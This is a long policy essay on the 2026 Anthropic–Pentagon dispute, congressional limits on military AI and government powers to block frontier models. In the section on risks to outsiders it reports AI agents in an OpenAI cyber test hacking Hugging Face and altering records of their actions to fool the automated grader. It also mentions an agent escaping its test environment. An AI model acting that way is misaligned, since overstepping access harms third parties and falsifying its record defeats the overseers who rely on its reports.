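The investor Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has spent years calling for more government oversight, answers that it matters how the government uses its control. He might support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety, but would still object if the chief closed them at random and demanded bribes to let people through. This seems to answer the charge of hypocrisy completely. The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon* argues that officials were the inconsistent ones, because they had spent years telling AI companies to build systems that refuse dangerous requests. Patel, however, thinks Anthropic was naive to call for regulation whose vague terms a government like this one could turn against the company.

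Wiblin rejects the charge that Anthropic was naive to resist a government that Thompson predicted would crush it. Part of his argument, made in March, is that a legal victory could protect the whole industry from economic coercion, so resistance was risky but not necessarily stupid. The two courts have since ruled in opposite directions, so the legal outcome is still unsettled.

On democracy, Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor. That is a good reason for a secretary to agree to limits, but it doesn't help a company whose customer has decided against them.

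### Asylum claims and unauthorised wars

A refusal is easy to defend when one dislikes the government, so Rozenshtein imagines a different president in 2029 and a supplier, xAI, that won't support asylum processing or civil-rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be able to drop xAI. By the same reasoning, xAI should be able to refuse. Anyone who defended Anthropic because businesses may choose their terms must accept xAI's refusal too, and must object if the president then tries to ruin xAI. The same applies to anyone who defended Anthropic on grounds of conscience, because opponents of asylum can be as sincere as opponents of surveillance.

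Refusing on grounds of reliability is different, because xAI would have to show that its model, Grok, was bad at the job. It might succeed. Rozenshtein quotes a complaint about Grok's "biased, misleading, antisemitic, and harmful outputs". Preventing abuse of power is a poor reason to refuse asylum work, because that work doesn't help a government entrench itself. Civil-rights enforcement is a harder case because it is coercive, and some people consider it an abuse. If a company could count anything it found oppressive as an abuse of power, this reason would be no different from conscience. A better test is whether a use would weaken people's ability to challenge or replace the government. Mass surveillance of citizens probably would, but civil-rights enforcement generally wouldn't, because its targets can go to court and vote against it.

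Patel imagines a future Democratic administration buying Starlink satellite internet from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk reserves the right to cancel if the military uses it in a war that Congress has not authorised. Patel says the clause sounds reasonable but that no army can give a company a "kill switch" on something it depends on. The fear of abuse is serious here, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. But Musk would have to decide whether Congress had authorised a particular war, which presidents and legislators often dispute, and he might cut the army off during the fighting.

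In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. Musk's clause would fail that test, but he could still decline to sell or let the contract lapse after proper notice.

A principle that protects one refusal from compulsion and punishment has to protect many others, including some that Anthropic's supporters would hate. Those supporters can accept the principle without approving of every refusal. The principle also has limits unrelated to AI, such as the American law that forbids businesses to turn customers away because of their race.

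### Unaccountable executives and selective red lines

The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* (2018) observed that technology companies hold "extraordinary power" when they decide how to respond to government requests for information. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Regulating Police Technology* describes how Google ended one contentious form of police surveillance on its own, while courts were still arguing about it three years later. The public had no say in Google's decision, whether or not they liked the result.

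Amodei partly agrees. His essay lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power and says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but leaves the underlying question to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics.

How much it matters that a company is not accountable to voters depends on why it refused. People don't usually ask whether a printer who turns down a job is accountable to voters. But if a company refuses in order to restrain the government, it is fair to ask who chose it for that task. The company's best answer is still that it is only withholding its own help.

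Other critics say that Anthropic's principles are selective. Rutter, in Small Wars Journal, contrasts the company's stand against the Pentagon with Amodei's optimism about an economy in which millions of people may lose their livelihoods before anything replaces them. That is a reason to doubt Anthropic's virtue in general, but the company could still be right about surveillance even if it is wrong about jobs.

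In January, Amodei wrote that domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda were bright red lines, and called autonomous weapons a harder case with legitimate uses. Yet Anthropic's two exceptions in February included autonomous weapons and left out propaganda. There may be a good explanation, since he objected to the weapons mostly because of present technology and missing safeguards. But the change suggests that the exceptions also reflected what was at issue in the negotiations. Such selectivity counts most against an appeal to conscience, which depends on sincerity. It hardly affects a company's freedom to choose its terms, which does not require a consistent philosophy.

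### When only one supplier can do the job

Ball noted that when the Pentagon reopened the contract, Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems. When several suppliers can do a job, a refusal by one delays the government and costs it money, but when only one can, its refusal determines what the state can do. Patel accepts this. He writes that if a single company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it would not be acceptable for that company to be private. He disagrees with Thompson mainly because he expects many competitors, so his defence of private refusal depends on that forecast.

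Claude had a head start on the classified networks, but other companies soon signed deals to join it there. A supplier with a temporary lead like that has a duty to allow time for a replacement. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineers to support them, for as long as the transition took.

A lasting monopoly would be more serious. The argument that a company is free to choose its terms would be much weaker, because it assumes that the other side can choose too. An unreliable model would still be unsafe even if it were the only one available, and engineers could still resign. But if a company could stop a government from spying on its citizens by refusing to help, it might also be able to stop the government from defending them.

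## The case that legislatures should set the limits

Several lawyers and policy analysts want Congress to write the rules for military AI. Nobody elected Amodei, and Hegseth was enforcing a policy that Congress had never voted on, so they conclude that neither man should have been settling the rules, least of all in a private contract negotiation.

### Why a refusal doesn't bind the government

Rozenshtein made this argument a week before the talks broke down. He thinks Anthropic may keep its limits and lose the contract, but that this wouldn't settle what the military may do with AI, because the government would get "unconstrained AI from someone else". Anthropic would avoid taking part in mass surveillance, but Americans would be no safer from it.

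He then argues that the questions behind the two red lines are open. Intelligence agencies might find real threats by having AI analyse public information, so people have to decide how much automated surveillance is too much. Autonomous weapons might sometimes kill fewer soldiers and civilians. Reasonable people disagree on these questions, and he says the American system gives such choices to Congress. A rule that depends on who runs Anthropic or the Pentagon may last only as long as those people stay in charge. A statute binds the government whichever supplier it uses, and it binds the next president unless Congress changes it.

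Congress already attaches conditions to weapons, intelligence collection and contractors. Rozenshtein suggests it could specify which AI systems the military may buy, tell companies what they must or must not build into them, and make the Pentagon report on how it uses them. When he wrote, Congress had imposed some reporting duties but no substantive rules on which military uses of AI were acceptable.

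His claim about substitutes was less true in February 2026 than it soon became, because Claude was then the only model on the classified networks and replacing it took months. But a delay of a few months limits the government much less than a rule would.

Castro reaches a similar conclusion and puts more weight on predictability. He argues that if the government can remove safeguards by using contract pressure, everyone will treat safeguards as negotiable. Some companies may leave the government market, and others may weaken their models' safeguards to stay in it. He wants Congress to set the boundaries and the Pentagon to write detailed doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

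Rozenshtein and Castro disagree about refusals trained into a model. Rozenshtein objects to companies constraining the government through product design, while Castro thinks some technical limits could serve as a backstop, as they do in aerospace. A statute could also settle whether a model sold to the army may refuse a lawful order.

### "Regulation by contract"

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals with individual suppliers instead of statutes or regulations. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, she calls this "regulation by contract" (Tillipman, 2026). Such deals bind only the parties that sign them. If the Pentagon promises not to use Claude for mass surveillance, it can still use another company's model, and the promise does not bind the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI said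 the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services, but a new agreement could change that.

Sometimes the government isn't a party to the terms that restrict a model's use. When a model reaches soldiers through a contractor such as Palantir, the restrictions may be in a commercial agreement between the contractor and the model's developer.

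The public has no formal part in these decisions. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed". Protests by employees and users had some effect, and by 2 March Altman had posted amended surveillance terms on X. But the protesters could not read the whole contract or vote on it.

Contracts also end, and Anthropic's 2025 agreement was for two years, but the Pentagon demanded new terms within months. The government has powers that ordinary customers lack, including ending a contract for its own convenience. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek a remedy later, normally money. Anthropic's deal was an "Other Transaction" agreement, a more flexible kind that falls outside the main procurement rules and includes even this procedure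 only if the parties write it in. If an agency used a model to compile files on protesters, paying the supplier two years later would not help the protesters.

Better purchasing rules might fix some of these faults, but they wouldn't give the public a vote. A clear advantage of contracts is that two parties can sign one without waiting for a legislative majority. The Pentagon operated under Anthropic's two restrictions when Congress had enacted nothing equivalent.

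### Congressional approval for the riskiest systems

A statute that lists banned uses has a different weakness, because legislators have to think of the uses beforehand. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) wants Congress to write some firm bans but doubts that it can foresee every choice that makes a government AI system safe or dangerous. He proposes also requiring the president to get Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions that are easiest to abuse.

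Part of O'Keefe's reasoning resembles Amodei's. Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own consciences and can go to prison for breaking the law. An AI system built to obey has no conscience of its own and can't be imprisoned, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The Senate already confirms department heads, and O'Keefe thinks the design of a system that does most of a department's work could matter at least as much as the choice of who runs the department.

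Congress would first define a set of "Protected Use Cases". His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. The law would ban AI in these areas by default, with standing exceptions for development and testing and for systems that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow ones. To deploy anything else, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its test results and safeguards, who could use it and for what. After negotiating changes, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting that one deployment. That law could set an expiry date, limit the scale or specify which later modifications were allowed. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

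O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, mortgage applications and other information that the government already holds lawfully. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably catch thousands of criminals. A malicious government could also use the system against its opponents and ignore its friends, and defendants rarely prove selective prosecution in court.

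A list of banned uses would have to either ban this system or allow it, and any use it omitted would be legal. Under O'Keefe's scheme, an overlooked use within a protected area stays illegal until Congress approves it, and Congress can approve a version with safeguards. Legislators could also weigh qualities that are hard to define in a statute, such as whether a model has good "character", much as senators assess a nominee. This may be optimistic, because a model, unlike a nominee, has no career to examine, and O'Keefe himself says that testing AI takes many judgement calls.

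His examples are all domestic, so unless Congress added foreign battlefields to the protected areas, the scheme would cover many of Anthropic's fears about surveillance but few of its fears about autonomous weapons.

### What Congress has proposed

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced on 17 March, is the 2026 bill closest to Anthropic's red lines. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, from using lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and from monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without a legal basis specific to the individual. The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover the commercial records that Amodei warned agencies could buy without a warrant. But the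 bill applies only to the department, so it would not restrict the FBI.

The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time. To do so, the secretary would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. The other two bans could not be waived.

More Senate bills followed by June, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The draft drew on several of the bills, and Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces much of what the committee took from them.

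| Senate bill | What it would forbid or require | What the committee did with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans on AI nuclear launch, on lethal force without human judgement and on domestic monitoring without an individual legal basis | Included bans in all three areas and dropped the waiver |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons, with systems sorted by how much human judgement they need | Used it as the basis for most of its text |
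| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Weapons that commanders understand and can control, and records of targeting decisions | Included substantial parts |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Audits of high-stakes uses, and a ban on AI in nuclear targeting as well as launch | Left out the ban on nuclear targeting |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and tests with civilians realistically present | Included a similar rule on the chain of command |
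| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly and Cotton) | A study of how AI affects soldiers' skills | Included it |

The committee's draft has no waiver, which makes it stricter on autonomous weapons than Slotkin's bill. It would require that commanders be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses. Liang finds the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democrats' proposals.

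The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from a Pentagon directive that never clearly defined it. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive. If the phrase were in a statute, the Pentagon could not drop it in the rewrite, which is the kind of durability Rozenshtein wants.

The House bill would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive itself and to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. It leaves the department more discretion, but parts of it cover more than weapons. It would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That includes software that suggests targets to a human, a use that the Senate proposals don't fully address, according to Just Security.

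The House passed its version of the defense policy bill on 22 July, but the Senate had failed eight days earlier to open debate on its own, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. In early December negotiators were reconciling the two versions and expected to release a final package within days, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Neither chamber had voted on that package, and it was not public which limits on military AI had survived. None of the separate bills had become law, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Other bills would let the government block the release of AI models but wouldn't limit what it does with the models it buys.

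### Whether Congress is up to the job

Congress had enacted no new limits nine months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, so the charge that legislatures are too slow has some force. But Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on 11 March, less than two weeks after the break, that Adam Schiff was already writing a bill. By June the Senate committee's Republican majority had accepted a text based largely on a Democratic one. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that a controversial measure would not have got that far.

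Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July because of military action against Iran and the size of the budget, not because of AI. Unrelated disputes like these can delay AI rules that are put in a huge defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that the whole bill faced an uncertain future. But Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so using this bill gives it a regular chance to correct its mistakes.

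An annual law will never keep up with new models, but some rules needn't change when models improve, such as a requirement that a human decide whether to kill someone. O'Keefe's default ban also shifts the burden of delay to the government, which has to wait if Congress does nothing. He acknowledges the worry that a gridlocked Congress could leave the government without useful tools.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because voters may have to learn from a lawsuit how their military chooses targets. In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated under oath that Grok had contributed to work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Just Security reports that the statement was filed in a lawsuit against xAI.

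Congress can see more than the public can. The defence act for 2026 gave it greater oversight of the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. Slotkin's bill would make the secretary notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver, in an unclassified document with a classified annex if necessary. O'Keefe would add a congressional AI research office with security-cleared staff and secure computers, where members could try out prototypes and each party would have its own experts.

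All of this depends on the executive telling Congress the truth, and Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay some notices for security reasons. But Congress can demand documents and withhold money, neither of which Anthropic could do.

The most serious objection is that a majority might vote for exactly what Anthropic refused to do. The Senate committee that proposed the new limits also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If Congress did authorise mass surveillance, the durability that Rozenshtein values in statutes would make that decision harder to reverse. A new defence secretary can quickly withdraw Hegseth's memorandum, but repealing a statute requires both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

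Supporters of legislation can answer that voters at least know whom to blame. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters gave Democrats both chambers in November, and that more than half of respondents in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance. Some of those voters may have been thinking about local data centres rather than drones, but the election shows that people can replace the legislators who make these decisions.

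This is less reassuring for a minority that most voters are happy to see watched. The Constitution gives such people some protection whatever Congress decides, if the courts enforce it. A company's freedom to refuse would also still matter to them, because a law that permits surveillance doesn't by itself require anyone to sell the government the tools.

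## The case for letting governments block AI models

Limits on how the government uses AI don't help with a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. The state would need the power to veto such a model's release, which could extend to stopping a company from training it at all. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress for rules of roughly this kind. The Trump administration, which says AI shouldn't be regulated, held back both companies' models without any such law.

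### Risks that fall on outsiders

A customer who buys a risky model has chosen to buy it, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have dealt with the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, several AI agents began communicating through a software repository that their test environments shared. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they believed it held some of the answers, and then altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A rule about sales wouldn't have protected it, because OpenAI hadn't put the model on sale.

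The other half of the argument is about competition. A company that spends three months making a model safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so every company might want all of them to be careful but not want to be the only one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes one pressure towards safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he doesn't think this is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that a single company behaving unsafely could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

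Companies sometimes hold back on their own, though the evidence from the autumn is mixed. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and said this had "a real competitive cost". But the Anthropic delay was about six weeks, and Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

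Amodei wants courts to keep making companies pay for the harm they do, but he thinks this liability can't ensure safety alone. He seems right, since no company could pay for a large enough disaster, and the payment would come too late for the victims. This argument supports a government veto over a few kinds of danger that spread beyond a model's customers, but it doesn't justify requiring a permit for every chatbot. If a model is merely bad at accounting, most of the harm falls on customers, who can complain or leave.

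### What Amodei and Altman proposed

Amodei's essay outlines a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or private testers they license would test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do.

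The fourth part of Amodei's proposal would slow AI development by requiring a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help to develop later ones. Anthropic already makes its own new models wait 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei worries that a model might soon build its successor with no human involved. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

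Under the fifth part, an agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without matching safeguards. This goes further than stopping models that fail a safety test. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile column, points out that the agency could block a model that presented no imminent risk. It could also block training, so the company might never find out what the model could have done.

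Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own essay the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Their reasoning about competition is close to Amodei's. In a passage quoted by Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they write that shared standards are essential so that more cautious developers aren't put at a disadvantage.

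They propose measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Perplexity may also be a poor guide to danger, since two models that predict text equally well can behave quite differently when given tools and a task.

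The essay is therefore closer to a proposed agreement among companies than to a government veto. OpenAI had been more specific in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules, including required evaluations before a model is deployed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

Some people think these measures are too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five parts but doubts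 that the testing rules would be effective. He expects that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little.

### How Washington blocked models in 2026

In early June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. It provided for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share models with the government up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required licenses through this order, because compulsory licensing needs statutory authority and the order invoked none.

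Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more powerful Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to make the company withdraw both models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. But American customers lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The models became available again on 1 July.

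OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", but called this the best way to get wider access approved.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework.

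An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that all this amounts to licensing in practice. Others had reached the same conclusion by the end of June. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the big question after 12 June was whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and that its treatment of GPT-5.6 answered that question. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise took the two cases as proof that the "voluntary" order had set up compulsory pre-approval.

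Two cases in a month are good evidence that the government could keep a leading model off the open market, but weaker evidence of a licensing system. Someone who applies for a licence normally knows what to submit, what standard applies and how to appeal. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a licence, and the model was off the open market three days later, while OpenAI accepted restrictions before its release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Google's autumn releases show that new models can still reach the market, but because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government cleared those models or never asked to see them.

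So Lawfare's description seems right about the government's power but rather generous about its procedure. That power also doesn't depend entirely on law. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a model when it intervened over the deployment of Mythos, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. By doing so, the company would have risked a worse relationship with the government. If companies give way for that reason, judges may never get to decide whether the government was allowed to ask.

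The administration can fairly reply that Congress had passed no law, that officials had security fears about a model already on sale, and that the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. But the administration published no threshold for deciding which models were too dangerous, so outsiders can't judge whether the withdrawal made anyone safer.

### The bills in Congress

A statute could at least specify who decides and on what grounds. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

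Anthropic had also been circulating its own confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* puts the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

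| Proposal | Who decides | What would justify a block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Danger, but with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | The same | Danger, or a release without prior approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The same, with government evaluators inside companies | Danger; the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws survive |
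| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent risk of catastrophe | Some state laws fall |
| Amodei's November outline | A qualified agency | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that outrun safeguards | States may go further in most areas |

The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the trigger. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. Under Anthropic's bill, the model would go on sale unless the government acted. To block it, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, although the company would hold most of the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in would not by itself have come close to meeting that standard. A government lawyer could only have argued that it showed what the model might do next.

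Anthropic's bill requires a judge to agree before the government can block a model. By contrast, when an American agency makes a decision, the company usually has to sue afterwards, unless the statute provides otherwise, and the judge mainly considers whether the agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds. Reviewing the decision afterwards lets the government act faster, but the company may lose months of sales before it wins. Requiring a judge's agreement first protects the company better, but a dangerous model could do damage before the hearing.

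Anthropic's position on state law has varied. In June it told Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The leaked bill would have overridden some of those rules. After safety advocates complained, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

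Anthropic's position on the veto moved in the same way. Its June policy framework would have let an agency block or pull models that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The bill it circulated privately was much weaker, and the November essay is stronger than either. Legislators would be sensible to hold Anthropic to the public version, even if it drafted a modest bill because it thought one could pass.

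Any of these proposals could take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI draft would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for several generations of models. Democrats take control of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed.

### Whether the rules would protect large companies

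In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) describes how this usually works, with large firms absorbing compliance costs and influencing common standards more easily than new ones can.

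Anthropic's June framework would address part of this by covering only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small start-ups would be exempt. A reply published in Hot Air is that the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress uses the same 10^25 threshold, while today's frontier models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times more, and California and New York chose 10^26. That criticism is fair, but it matters less if the law keeps the financial tests, because few small companies would then be covered. Without those tests, the threshold would cover many firms that are far from the frontier.

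The American Conservative also objects to the people who would do the checking. It alleges that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason to have the government choose and pay the evaluators, even though they don't show that either evaluator's findings are wrong. Amodei's outline permits the government to do this but doesn't require it.

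Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the government's decision in June to hold back the products of the two companies that supposedly stood to gain. It is more plausible as a forecast. Established companies could adapt to a regulator, but a developer that publishes its model weights might not be able to, because nobody can recall the copies if the regulator later changes its mind.

Chinese developers might gain more than either. Hot Air notes that an American law would bind only American laboratories, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, scores almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delayed the next model by its full length, it would use up a sixth to a half of that lead, and the loss could recur with each generation. He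 would make up for it by tightening controls on chips, blocking China's remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft. Those measures might not be enough, so delay could still help Chinese developers even if the regulator is honest.

### Whether a government would misuse the veto

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it could block companies' revenue to extract concessions. These might begin as safety measures and end as controls on what a model may say. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone prefers, and fears that control will end up with intelligence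 agencies or "capricious political appointees".

Le Pogam overstates the case a little, because Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June he also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). But his fifth principle makes those safeguards harder to write. A judge can examine whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but would find it much harder to review an official's opinion that a model is too capable for its safeguards, because so much depends on where the official drew the line. Careful procedure also takes time, which makes the veto less useful against a model that is already running.

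The present arrangement offers less protection than any of the bills. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. The Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models while the company was suing the government over the Pentagon's designations. The department may have acted purely on security grounds, and its treatment of OpenAI suggests it wasn't only acting on a grudge. But it published no standard that outsiders could use to check this.

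### Whether Anthropic is being consistent

Amodei wants the government to be able to block Claude, yet he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for everything the law allows. He had argued for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department pulled his company's models.

Anthropic can consistently support a government's power to block AI models and claim a right to refuse some uses of its own. A drug company can likewise accept that a regulator must approve its medicines and still refuse to supply them for executions. The approval power lets the state stop the company from doing something dangerous, but doesn't entitle the state to the company's help. Both of Anthropic's positions also restrain what people do with AI, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous might reasonably hold both. Anthropic can also support the power to block models while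 objecting that what happened in June lacked a fair process, just as someone who supports criminal courts can object to a particular trial.

The positions are harder to reconcile if Anthropic refused the Pentagon because it distrusted the government's judgement. Amodei argued that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind and that tools like these could help a government escape its restraints. A government that might misuse Claude might also misuse a power to decide which models exist. Anthropic's leaked bill is at least consistent with that distrust, because it sets a very high threshold and requires a judge to agree first. The November outline depends on much more confidence in officials.

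A government could also use its veto over models to overcome a company's veto over uses. If it could delay a model worth billions of dollars, it could offer to allow the release in return for a contract that permits all lawful uses. Even without an open threat, Anthropic might give up its two restrictions after the first delayed launch. A statute could reduce this danger by confining the regulator to listed risks, requiring written reasons and forbidding it to consider what terms the developer offers to government customers. Without a rule like the last one, Anthropic would be asking Congress to give the government a better way to overrule it than Hegseth had in February.

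## The case for public ownership of AI companies, and the case against

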